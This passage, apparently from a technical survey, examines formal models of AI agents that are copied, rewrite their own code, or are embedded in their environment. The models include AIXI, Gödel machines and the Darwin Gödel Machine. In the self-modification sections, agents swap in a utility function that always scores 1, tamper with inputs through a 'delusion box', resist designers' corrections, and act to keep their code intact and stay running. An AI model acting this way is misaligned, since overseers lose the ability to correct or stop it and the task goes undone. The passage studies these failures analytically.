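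Suppose the memory is a string of 20 ones and the possible actions are 0 and 1. A "copycat" environment, which stores the agent's own actions as its memory, produces this string at step 20 for only one of the 2²⁰ action sequences, while an environment that always stores ones produces it for all of them. Apart from the prior weights, the formula therefore gives the second environment about a million times more weight. This is odd if the agent's policy is to choose 1 every time, because the copycat environment would then be certain to produce this memory too. The formula leaves out the policy because including it would bring back the regress. Orseau and Ring suggest that there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

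A program that flips coins can refine this new ideal, but trace inclusion is the wrong test of whether it does. If the ideal gives both actions a positive probability, it permits every finite sequence of lefts and rights, including a thousand lefts in a row. The proof would have to compare the program's probabilities with the specification's, and it would not apply to AIXI, which is a different ideal.

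### Slots

Orseau (2014) moved from altered memories to copied agents in *The Multi-Slot Framework*. A slot is a place that can hold one agent, such as a computer or a robot body. At each step, every agent sends an action. The environment then copies the contents of some slots to others, empties any slot it copied nothing into, and sends an observation to each remaining agent. An agent that stays where it is counts as copied to its own slot. The agents can't see their slot numbers, the copying, or one another's actions. The full definitions and proofs are in two papers in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), edited by Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider.

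Orseau considers only environments in which the copies don't affect one another. This avoids the unsolved problem of how an AIXI-like agent should reason about another agent as powerful as itself, and leaves only the question of what an agent should expect when it is about to be copied.

A slot can receive a copy from only one other slot at a time, so each agent has exactly one past, even if that past runs through several slots. Its future can branch. Orseau lists many ways to decide which future observations belong to the agent, including those of all its copies, those of its first copy, or those in whichever slot has the number of the *t*th prime at step *t*. All of them give well-defined agents, and three get a full treatment:

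- The *copy-centered* agent counts the futures of all its direct copies equally.
- The *static slot-centered* agent counts only what happens in one slot fixed in advance, like an investor who cares about a single bank account.
- The *dynamic slot-centered* agent estimates which slot it is in now and counts only what happens there.

The copy-centered agent has to average its copies' rewards, because adding them up can give an infinite total. If the number of copies doubles at every step and the discount factor is 0.9, the total weight of the rewards grows by a factor of 1.8 per step.

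A subtler problem for the dynamic agent is that its successor may have different priorities. Suppose the agent knows it is in slot 1, and the environment is about to copy it to slots 1 and 2 and send both copies the same observation. The agent cares only about slot 1, but its successor there won't know which slot it is in and will plan for both. The agent must account for this when it chooses its present action.

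### Teleportation, with and without a leftover copy

*Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, the second of the two papers, gives these agents a choice between staying put for a reward of R′ and teleporting for a reward of R. In the cut-and-paste version, the environment moves the agent to another slot. In the delayed-deletion version, it copies the agent to the new slot and leaves the original in place. The copy receives R. The original receives 0, and the environment deletes it one step later.

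Suppose first that the agents know these rules. In the cut-and-paste version, the copy-centered agent simply takes the larger reward. In the delayed-deletion version, let W be its value for teleporting at every opportunity, and γ the discount factor. Half the weight goes to the new copy and half to the original, so

W = ½ · (R + γW) + ½ · 0, which gives W = R/(2 − γ)

Staying put forever is worth R′/(1 − γ). The agent therefore teleports only if

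R > R′ · (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

R must be more than 11 times R′ when γ = 0.9, and more than 101 times R′ when γ = 0.99. Making a copy that exists for one step leads to the same equation for W as an action that gives R with probability ½ and otherwise kills the agent, so the two affect the decision in the same way.

AIXI doesn't know the rules and has no concept of a slot, but it can learn from the percepts that follow each choice. The original never gets another chance to teleport, so every agent that faces the choice remembers receiving R each time it teleported before. These agents have identical histories in both versions of the experiment. After enough experience, AIXI will teleport in both if R exceeds R′ by a fixed margin, however small.

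| Agent | Cut and paste | Delayed deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centered, knows the rules | Teleports if R > R′ | Teleports if R > 11R′ (with γ = 0.9) |
| Slot-centered, knows the rules | Stays if R′ > 0 | Stays if R′ > 0 |
| AIXI, after enough experience | Teleports if R is larger than R′ by a fixed margin | Same |

Orseau compares AIXI's optimism to an anthropic effect, in which only survivors see the evidence. The agent in the previous section that survived ten uses of a deadly action is an example, but it had only one history and might have died in it. In the copying case, some version of the agent always survives, and whether AIXI is making a mistake depends on whether the deleted original's future was also AIXI's.

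More information doesn't always settle this. Orseau gave learning versions of these agents a hypothesis class containing only environments with delayed deletion, which differ in the slots they use. The copy-centered learner then behaves exactly like the agent that knows the rules. The static slot-centered learner can't find out which slot it is in. If R = R′ and somebody forces it to follow any fixed computable policy for long enough, it will follow that policy forever. It gives weight only to hypotheses in which it has always stayed in its chosen slot. In some of these, departing from the policy would move it to another slot, and the chance of this outweighs anything it could gain by changing.

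Orseau's talk includes a similar thought experiment about people. Tonight, while you sleep, a machine will duplicate you. One copy will wake up in a blue room and get $100,000, and the other will wake up in a red room and die painlessly. You refuse, but somebody forces you through the same procedure, unpaid, for 1,000 nights. Each morning, you remember having woken up in the blue room every time. You might now accept the deal, but the organizers then tell you that tonight the left and right copies will swap rooms. The swap gives you no reason to refuse if you identify with all the copies, but it does if you believe you have always been the left copy, because you would then expect to wake up in the red room.

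### Which copy is the abstract agent?

Copying an agent is compatible with refinement as long as the copies stay synchronized. Two deterministic programs with the same memory take the same actions when they receive the same percepts, so a refinement mapping can send them both to one abstract AIXI. Engineers could run the steel box and its backup this way. Adding the coin that solved the problem for the agent with the rewritten memory would probably make the boxes diverge within a few flips, unless they shared the results.

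Suppose the copies share the history h and take action a, after which one receives the percept e and the other e′. The machine's state now contains the histories h a e and h a e′. The abstract AIXI has only one history, so the mapping can use only one of these, and the specification gives no basis for choosing between them. The visible events also no longer match, because the machine produces two actions per step and the abstract agent produces one.

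The engineer could decide in advance that the mapping follows slot 1. If the environment then deletes the agent in slot 1, the abstract agent stops and violates liveness, although a working copy continues in slot 2. If the mapping jumps to slot 2 instead, the abstract history changes from one beginning with h a e to one beginning with h a e′. AIXI's specification doesn't allow this change, because its histories only grow. In Orseau and Ring's terms, the jump would modify the agent's memory, even though nobody has altered either copy's record.

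A prophecy variable could avoid the jump. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* explains that such a variable predicts the future, and helps when the specification makes a decision before it has to. The engineer could add one that predicts which copy will survive, and have the mapping follow that copy from the moment of copying. With delayed deletion, the abstract agent would then always teleport safely and receive R, and the original's reward of 0 would never appear in its trace. The proof would have the same survivor's bias as AIXI. If both copies survive, the prediction doesn't determine which one the mapping should follow.

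Choosing which copy to follow in hindsight is also too permissive. Orseau describes an environment that duplicates every agent at every step and sends 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. After ten steps there are 1,024 agents, one of which has received only 1s. If these numbers are rewards, an engineer who chose to follow that copy would find that it meets even the requirement of always receiving the maximum reward.

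The remaining option is to map each slot to its own abstract agent. Each copy has one past, so an engineer with an AIXI oracle could check that past and would find every action optimal by AIXI's calculation. But the specification would then need rules for creating and deleting agents, which AIXI's doesn't have. The previous section's relation in expected reward also requires the designer to decide whose rewards count. With R′ = 0.5, R = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, always teleporting with delayed deletion is worth 6 if only the survivor counts and about 0.55 if both copies do. Staying put is worth 5, so the designer's choice determines whether a program that teleports is optimal or loses most of the value it could have had by staying put.

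## Does refinement survive a program that rewrites itself?

Refinement proofs, including those that use Arora and Kulkarni's fault models, usually assume that the program's text is fixed. An agent that can edit its own program violates this assumption even when no fault occurs, so the proof has to treat the program as part of the state. It then needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. Here, the invariant is that the program now running refines the specification from the current history onward. The proof must show that if the first program meets this condition, every successor it installs will too.

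### Actions that choose the next program

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give every action two parts. One is a world action, such as moving an arm, and the other is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. The name can be a piece of program text, which an interpreter turns into a policy. An agent that wants to stay as it is names its current policy every time. (An action can't contain a whole policy, because a policy assigns an action to every history, and the set of policies would then have to be larger than itself.)

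The model covers both deliberate reprogramming, as when a robot plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and accidents, as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a learning program uses one fixed rule to map histories to actions even as its behavior changes.

In a variant of the model, the agent names a new utility function, and its next policy is whatever is optimal for that function. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and AIXI's reward is a special case. Let π and u be the current policy and utility function, π′ and u′ the ones that the action installs, and h′ the history after the next percept. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to value an action:

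- *Hedonistic:* the average of u′(h′) + γ · V(π, h′)
- *Ignorant:* the average of u(h′) + γ · V(π, h′)
- *Realistic:* the average of u(h′) + γ · V(π′, h′)

The average is over the next percept, and γ is the discount factor. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent judges the whole future by its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts that the installed policy will choose those actions. AIXI's value formula is the ignorant type, since the same π appears on both sides.

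Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent's work earns 1 at every step. While working at the first step, the agent can keep its program or install a successor that will earn nothing. Everitt and colleagues don't divide by the total discount, so the highest possible value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

| Value function | Value of keeping the program | Value of installing the useless successor |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 10 |
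| Ignorant | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | 10 | 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 1 |

The hedonistic and ignorant agents are indifferent. If the work earned only 0.5 per step, the hedonistic agent would behave worse and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, because that would be worth 10 and keeping the original would be worth 5.

### What each agent installs

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each value function. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to install a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. The one-line proof is that every later step then scores 1, and no policy can total more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command to change its own utility function. After the change, it has no reason to win at chess. At worst, it acts only to stay running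 and keep receiving the new scores, which could make it hard to stop.

For an ignorant agent, two policies have the same value if they take the same world actions but install different successors at one step. The value formula doesn't use the successor, and the theorem assumes that percepts and utilities don't depend on it either. An optimal ignorant agent can therefore install any successor. If AIXI's world actions are the visible events, its first program can be a perfect refinement and its second can be useless, and installing the second doesn't violate the value formula at that moment.

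The theorem about realistic agents shows that they preserve the invariant. If the first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic value, every policy the agent later installs acts optimally at every history it actually reaches. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy acts optimally, and the agent could choose a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. Choosing π₁ instead would be at least as good after every percept and strictly better after that one. Because the agent's belief gives every percept a positive probability, π₁ is also strictly better on average, so an optimal policy would not choose the worse successor.

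Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. This result is too weak for refinement, which concerns everything the program may do, and it also holds for ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

They also prove that any self-modifying policy has the same realistic value as some fixed policy that chooses only world actions. The fixed policy takes the same world actions as the self-modifying agent but leaves out the names. This construction acts as a refinement mapping. The installed program becomes hidden state, like the counter's carry flag, and an ordinary Cartesian agent can be the specification for a program that keeps changing.

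### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers only histories that the agent reaches through its own choices. It therefore guarantees trace inclusion but not the strictest match with AIXI. A realistic agent may install a successor that does nothing after any history containing an action the agent wouldn't have chosen. If an operator or a crossed wire then changes a single action, the successor stops acting.

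The agent's percepts must also not depend on which program it installs. This condition excludes a supervisor who reads the code and reacts to it, like the one in Langlois and Everitt's third simulated world. Under this condition, the agent may install a faster program that takes the same actions, but it has no reason to prefer that program because both have exactly the same value.

The agent must already know what its modifications do. The rover avoids the rock only if it knows that a collision has the same effect as installing a broken policy. The anvil problem is about agents that can't represent this. Everitt and colleagues call learning such consequences an important next step.

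Exact optimality also matters. Suppose the first program in the example does its work and installs a successor that works for 21 more steps and then does nothing forever. The agent then loses 10 · 0.9²² ≈ 0.98 of a possible 10. The first program can follow the same plan after any history, so it is always within 10 percent of the best possible value, yet the agent stops for good at step 23. No computable program matches AIXI exactly, so a real implementation would be vulnerable to this failure. An engineer would have to require every installed program to be ε-optimal, and the agent would then need a way to check its successors.

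Even without these limits, a realistic agent has the serious drawback of resisting correction. If the designers wrote the wrong utility function and want to replace it, the corrected successor will usually score worse by the old function, so the agent will resist the change. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent designed to learn its utility function may modify itself to stop learning, and that an agent designed to explore may modify itself to stop exploring, because exploring typically lowers expected utility. In refinement terms, this resistance is the same property as the guarantee, since the invariant ties every successor to the original specification, including its mistakes.

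### When the environment writes the code

The chess agent with realistic values would keep its utility function, but it might still tamper with the chess program to make it report a win. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this kind of tampering together with changes to the agent's code. In a companion paper from the same year, they let the environment read the code but not write it. The agent could still change its own code, and it in effect died if a change left it unable to pursue its utility.

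LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes such a death, in which the agent receives an extremely high reward if it turns itself into a program that can take only one default action. Suppose the agent now receives 0.8 per step, worth 8 in all, and someone offers it 1 per step forever, worth 10. If a false offer yields no reward, the expected value of accepting is 10 times the probability that the offer is genuine, so the agent accepts when that probability is above 80 percent. If the offer turns out to be false, the simpleton can't correct the mistake. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because the reward depends on which program the agent installs.

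Ring and Orseau model tampering with a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets the agent alter its inputs before it receives them. Each action includes a small program for the box, and this program can replace the reward with 1. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having the box, and r the reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P per step, and not using it is worth less than P · r + (1 − P). A reward-seeking agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r is 0.5.

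They then let the environment both read and write the agent's code. The agent proposes its next program as part of its action, but the environment returns the program that will actually run. An outside device with unlimited speed still executes it. The agent's starting code values an action as

v(h, a) = Σ over (o, c) of ρ(o, c | h a) · [w · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

where o is the observation, c the returned code, h′ the new history, ρ the agent's belief and w the weight on that step. The action c(h′) is the one that the returned code would choose, so this is a realistic value function. However, the induction no longer works. An agent that never proposes a bad successor can still receive one. The invariant now needs an assumption about the environment, much as seL4's proofs assume that nobody tampers with the hardware.

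For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. In one special case, an optimal reward-seeking agent that knows its environment behaves exactly like this survival agent. Two conditions define the case:

- The environment can only leave the agent intact or replace it with a simpleton, which always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0.
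- The agent can set its reward to 1 without losing any other information, including what the true reward would have been.

As long as the code is intact, the agent sets the box to output 1 and receives 1. If the environment replaces the code, the simpleton receives 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is the original, which is the survival agent's utility function. The two agents look equally far ahead, so they have the same best actions.

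In this case the invariant can hold while the agent does no useful work. The agent protects its program from change, and the program maximizes reward as specified, but the reward no longer depends on the task. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also use the box, which blinds them to the world and makes it harder for them to notice threats to their code. A knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it generates itself. It still tries to survive, but only because it has to be intact to learn.

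Protecting the code can also prevent learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that leaves the survival agent alone after action 1, but deletes its program for one step after action 0 and then restores it. Once the agent gives this environment enough weight, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, or even useful for survival, the agent won't find out. An engineer who used crash refinement would treat the deletion as a brief crash with perfect recovery, but the survival agent counts it as a lost step and stops exploring to avoid that loss.

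### Rewriting only with a proof

A cautious agent could install a program only after proving the change beneficial. Schmidhuber (2003) worked out such a design in *Gödel Machines*. The machine starts with a proof searcher and an ordinary problem solver that deals with the environment. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, what is known about the environment, and the utility function. In one sample axiom, the instruction pointer, which tracks the next instruction to execute, increases by one at each step unless there is a jump or an overflow.

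The searcher runs through programs that generate proofs until one of them proves a target theorem of the form

utility of switching to the new program at time t > utility of continuing with the current one

If enough time remains before t, the machine waits until t and then transfers control to the new program. The new program may rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher, but not parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

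Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. Comparing only two programs is enough to show this because continuing with the current program includes continuing the search, so its utility already includes any better rewrite the machine would find later. The proof also covers all further rewrites that the new program would make. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the levels at which a system might reason about itself into one.

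A realistic agent compares successors in a similar way, but the Gödel machine must find a proof. It has to ignore improvements that it can't prove from its axioms or that take too long to prove. It also need not stay close to its first program. Schmidhuber considers a machine that starts with AIXItl, the computable variant of AIXI, in a world where pressing a lever repeatedly gives the maximum reward. AIXItl begins with a very long set-up phase that earns no reward, so a short proof can show that the machine should abandon AIXItl and press the lever. The machine then no longer refines AIXItl, although it does better by its utility function. Each such proof guarantees that the new program improves on the previous one, but this is refinement only if the specification is stated in terms of utility.

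Fetzer's objection applies to the hardware axioms too, since a real machine may not obey them. Proofs also don't correct a badly chosen reward. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would still use a delusion box.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares show why this matters when the successor also acts on proofs.

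Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests better actions. Each suggestion must come with a proof, in some formal theory T, that the action has at least as high an expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and then acts. One possible action is to install a successor with the same design. (The model reserves some probability for the case where the boundary between agent and environment breaks down and the successor doesn't run as designed.)

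The agent would like to justify the successor as follows:

1. The successor's fallback is at least as good as the current one.
2. The successor will either use its fallback or act on a proof in T that another action is at least as good.
3. Whatever T proves is true, so in both cases the result is good enough.

To use step 3, T must itself prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for the relevant statements φ. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that a theory can prove this about a statement only if it already proves the statement, a limit that *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) also explains. If T proved the implication for every statement, it would prove that 0 = 1. If T proved it just for statements about the successor's choices, it would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst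 policy there is. The Löbian obstacle is that with a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, the argument fails at step 3 and the agent can't justify the successor.

An agent that is granted step 3 can put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. If it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same program. It reasons that it will then either press the button or have a valid argument that the button will be pressed later, so waiting is fine. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button, which they call the procrastination paradox. Each wait passes the agent's check, but the whole run violates a liveness property, and checking successors one at a time doesn't reveal this. An agent using ZFC can't justify waiting, so it presses the button.

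Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In one, each program uses a weaker theory than the program before it. T₀ is ZFC, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds the principle that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that starts with T₇ can install a successor that uses T₆, and so on, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't justify another in the same way.

The other solution uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which trusts the next, so the rewrites never have to stop. Each theory trusts the next only on statements that a condition holds at every time, and a program must be able to check that condition up to any given time. "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" is such a condition if the environment is computable. Statements of this form are typical safety properties, whereas "the button is eventually pressed" is a liveness property and doesn't have this form. Comparisons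 of discounted utility can also have this form if the expected utilities and discounts are computable. AIXI's mixture is not computable, so this result doesn't extend to AIXI itself.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines also face the obstacle. A Gödel machine can't prove that a successor using the same theory is consistent, and it has a similar problem evaluating the option of staying as it is. If its axioms were inconsistent, its future proof search might approve any policy, and that policy could happen to be the best one. Because the machine can't rule this out, Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't prove any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

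That conclusion seems too broad. In the lever example, continuing to search always takes some unrewarded time, so even a lucky discovery would come too late to match pressing the lever at once. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, under which the machine may switch if the new program is at least as good. If the machine can prove that a new program behaves exactly like the old one, the two have the same utility, and the machine doesn't have to assume that either program's proofs are sound. An exact refinement of the current program can therefore avoid the obstacle. The hard case is a successor that will base new decisions on proofs nobody has seen yet.

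The obstacle concerns what the agent can prove, and the invariant may be true even if the agent can't prove it. An engineer who believes that ZFC proves only truths can accept the whole chain of successors from outside. Some work tries to let the agent do this itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite, so that the successor thinks but doesn't act. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic of belief until Löb's theorem no longer follows, for agents that don't always know whether they know something. Replacing proof with probability isn't necessarily enough, since Fallenstein and Soares report that one such system runs into almost the same procrastination paradox.

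### Testing successors instead

Recent systems that rewrite themselves mostly use tests to check their changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, a Python program that uses a fixed language model to edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the Polyglot benchmark. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

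To enter the archive, a new version only has to run and still be able to edit code. This condition is far weaker than refinement and doesn't even require improvement. In the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored lower than their parents. Such drops don't harm the search, because the system can go back to any earlier agent in the archive, and versions of the system without the archive did worse. An agent in the steel box with a single running program can't go back. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks miss a property such as safety, repeated rewriting could make the problem worse.

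The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this is plausible only for coding. They built a successor system in which the agent can also rewrite the procedure that produces new versions. Each result below is the median of five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

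| Task | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Polyglot programming tasks | 0.084 | 0.267 |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

Some of the gain on papers came from learning to give answers in the required format, which the first agent never did. When the researchers kept the improvement procedure fixed, the last two scores were only 0.0 and 0.213. The full system still couldn't change the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which agents to develop. *Hyperagents* doesn't claim to have shown unlimited self-improvement.

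The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another descendant, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. Such a score is closer to the realistic value function, which counts what successors will do, than a score for the agent's own work would be.

A test can favor a worse program by chance, and over many rewrites such mistakes become likely. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the total risk. The machine compares each candidate with the current program on fresh data and installs the candidate only if it passes a statistical test at a level fixed in advance. To keep the risk of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement to at most 5 percent over the whole run, the k-th test can use the level 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These levels add up to 0.05, and the chance of at least one mistake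 can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

In 2,000 simulated runs of a small numerical problem, each with 40 rounds, accepting candidates after a quick screening led to at least one bad change in 76.5 percent of runs. The proposed method, which tests candidates at stricter significance levels, led to none but needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing every candidate at the ordinary 5 percent level also led to no bad changes, and it needed slightly fewer comparisons than the proposed method. The stricter levels also make real improvements harder to accept. In one setting, the chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 fell from 29 percent at the 5 percent level to under 5 percent at the level used for the tenth test.

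The guarantee concerns a program's average score on a chosen test, so a successor can pass and still do badly in rare situations. It also doesn't compare the future rewrites that would follow from accepting or rejecting a candidate, as a Gödel machine's proof does. Wu and colleagues also require a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite, containing the evaluator, the test data and a record of how much of the allowed risk has been used. Like a file system's recovery code, this layer has to run on some physical machine. If it shares a disk with the agent, an action that corrupts the disk can void the guarantee without installing a new program.

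## What does space-time embedded intelligence put in place of the outside agent?

The repairs examined so far all leave part of the agent outside the world. Even in Ring and Orseau's 2011 models, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code, a separate device of unlimited speed runs that code. Orseau and Ring removed the device a year later in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. Their agent is a string of bits in the environment's memory, and it computes only as much as the environment computes for it. They derived this agent in stages, starting from a way of scoring Cartesian agents.

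### Scoring every agent

AIXI's definition picks out the best policy but doesn't rank the rest. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any agent. They collected informal definitions of human intelligence from experts, extracted the essential features and turned them into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ over ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the policy π, and V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of π in the environment ν. The sum covers only computable environments whose total reward over the agent's lifetime is at most 1, and this restriction takes the place of a discount.

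Suppose the programs for the two earlier left-or-right environments are 3 and 5 bits long, and a correct choice at step t earns a reward of 2⁻ᵗ. A policy that always goes left gets a total reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so it scores 2⁻³ = 0.125. Always going right scores 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031. A policy that goes left first and switches to right if it gets no reward loses only the first step's reward in the second environment, so it scores 0.125 + 0.5 · 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.141.

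AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximizes the same kind of weighted average. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* notes that the scores depend on the universal computer that defines program length, just as AIXI's choices do. The measure also ignores how long a policy takes to compute. Orseau and Ring point out that an actual agent designed by this standard would compute forever and never act.

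### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had proposed a standard that counts computing time in 1995, before AIXI existed. In Orseau and Ring's account of it, *bounded optimality* starts from a particular computer M and considers only programs that M can run. At each step of the interaction, M runs the program for a fixed time, such as 0.01 seconds, and picks up at the next step where it left off. If the program hasn't produced an action in time, M sends a default action. The value of a program π is its average utility over a set Q of environments:

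V(π, Q) = Σ over q in Q of p(q) · u(h(π, q))

Here p(q) is the probability of environment q, h(π, q) is the history that π produces in q, and u is the utility of that history. The bounded-optimal program has the highest value of any program that M can run.

Suppose a careful program would earn 1 per action but needs three time steps to choose each one, and the default action earns 0. It averages 1/3 per step, so a rough program that earns 0.7 on every step does better on this machine. On a processor three times as fast, the careful program earns 1 per step and does better than the rough one. Late answers therefore lower the score, whereas AIXI's definition can't represent them.

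Orseau and Ring merge the two standards. They keep Legg's broad range of environments, limit the program to T computing steps per interaction and l bits of memory, and let it name its own successor. The value of a program π after history h is

V(π, h) = Σ over (a, π′) of π(a, π′ | o) · Σ over o′ of ρ(o′ | h a) · [γₜ u(h a o′) + V(π′, h a o′)]

where o is the latest observation, a the action, π′ the successor and o′ the next observation. ρ (the Greek letter rho) gives the probabilities of observations. They suggest thinking of it as a universal mixture biased by everything people know about the real world. The weights γₜ add up to 1.

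This value function is realistic in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, because it uses π′ to choose the later actions. Unlike AIXI, which has a perfect memory of the whole history, the program receives only the latest observation, so it has to write any information needed later into its successor, within the same l bits.

There are fewer than 2^(l+1) programs of at most l bits, so one of them must be the best, and the machine can run it. The definition is still uncomputable, because finding that program means comparing averages over a universal mixture. The agent is also still Cartesian, because the environment responds to its actions but can't read or change the l bits.

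### Code that the environment can read and write

Next, Orseau and Ring move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which makes the agent *space-embedded*. As in the 2011 model, the environment can replace the agent's next program, and an outside device does the computing. Time and memory are unlimited for now.

The separate channels for actions and observations then become unnecessary. An environment that can write anything into the agent's memory can write an observation there too, and it can read an action from the same place. Let x be whatever the program outputs, and let h be the record of all programs and outputs so far. Then

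V(πₜ, h) = Σ over x of πₜ(x) · Σ over πₜ₊₁ of ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h πₜ x) · [γₜ u(h πₜ x πₜ₊₁) + V(πₜ₊₁, h πₜ x)]

Unlike AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine, a space-time embedded agent can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. An engineer could give a Gödel machine a protocol for receiving new code from outsiders together with proofs that the code is better, but Orseau and Ring note that this would cover only one restricted kind of outside change.

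Because the environment has access to the agent's code, there is also no agent that does at least as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. For any reward-seeking agent π, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that recognizes π and, at every step, gives it a reward of 0 but gives any other agent a reward of 1.

An ordinary trap can have a similar effect. If going left first leads to a reward of 0 forever and going right first leads to 1 forever, an agent that starts by going left will never catch up. But that trap affects every agent that goes left equally, whereas Orseau and Ring's environment gives a particular program 0 whatever it does. If an engineer adds one idle instruction to π's code, the new program takes exactly the same actions but earns 1 per step. AIXI's definition treats two programs with the same policy as the same agent, and refinement relies on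 this, but the two programs can have opposite values once the environment can read their code.

A simplicity-weighted average gives this extreme example almost no weight, because an environment that singles out one program has to contain a description of it. If the program has a million bits and can't be compressed, the environment's weight is around 2^(−1,000,000). People who read code are a more realistic concern. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau predicted that advanced AI systems would face a gigantic number of attempts to crack and modify them. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also counts being predicted by other agents among the main problems for an AI system in the real world, and proposes a self-modeling design partly to avoid it.

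### The environment as the computer

The outside device is the last thing to go. It can be faster than anything in the environment, whereas a real agent has only the computing power that its world provides. Orseau and Ring therefore let the environment run the agent's code. In the previous equation, the program determined the probability of each output x. Now ρ determines that as well, since producing x is just another thing that happens in the environment. Each step then consists of two events governed by the same law: the environment computes an output from the current bits, and then it computes the next bits. Merging the two gives the final definition:

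π* = the program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁)

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The symbols now have these meanings:

- π₁ is the string of bits that the designer writes into the environment.
- πₜ is what that part of the environment contains at step t. It may be the same program, an improved one, or garbage.
- ρ is the law of the environment, or the designer's best estimate of it. It covers physics, hardware, people and the running of the program.
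- u is the utility, between 0 and 1, of everything the memory has contained so far.
- γₜ is the weight of step t.
- l is the greatest length, in bits, that the first program may have.

The time limit T is gone because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. This also lets the agent improve the hardware that runs it, which AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine can neither predict nor control.

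The length limit l has to stay because nobody knows before the first step which environment the program will face, and without a limit the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to π₁, and from then on the agent can grow as large as the environment allows.

AIXI's definition takes a maximum at every step, while the new definition takes only one, before anything has happened. The sum after that maximum describes what then happens to the program's bits. If the program drops an anvil on its own memory, ρ gives the probability that the memory is crushed, and u gives the utility of what is left. The calculation includes these effects even if the program doesn't represent them.

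The definition also avoids a problem of self-reference. An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions changes the world by calculating, so it would have to predict the effects of its own prediction. Orseau and Ring score every program from outside and choose the best, without specifying how it should handle this problem. The chosen program will reason about itself only to the extent that doing so raises its score.

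### A shared tape and a beating heart

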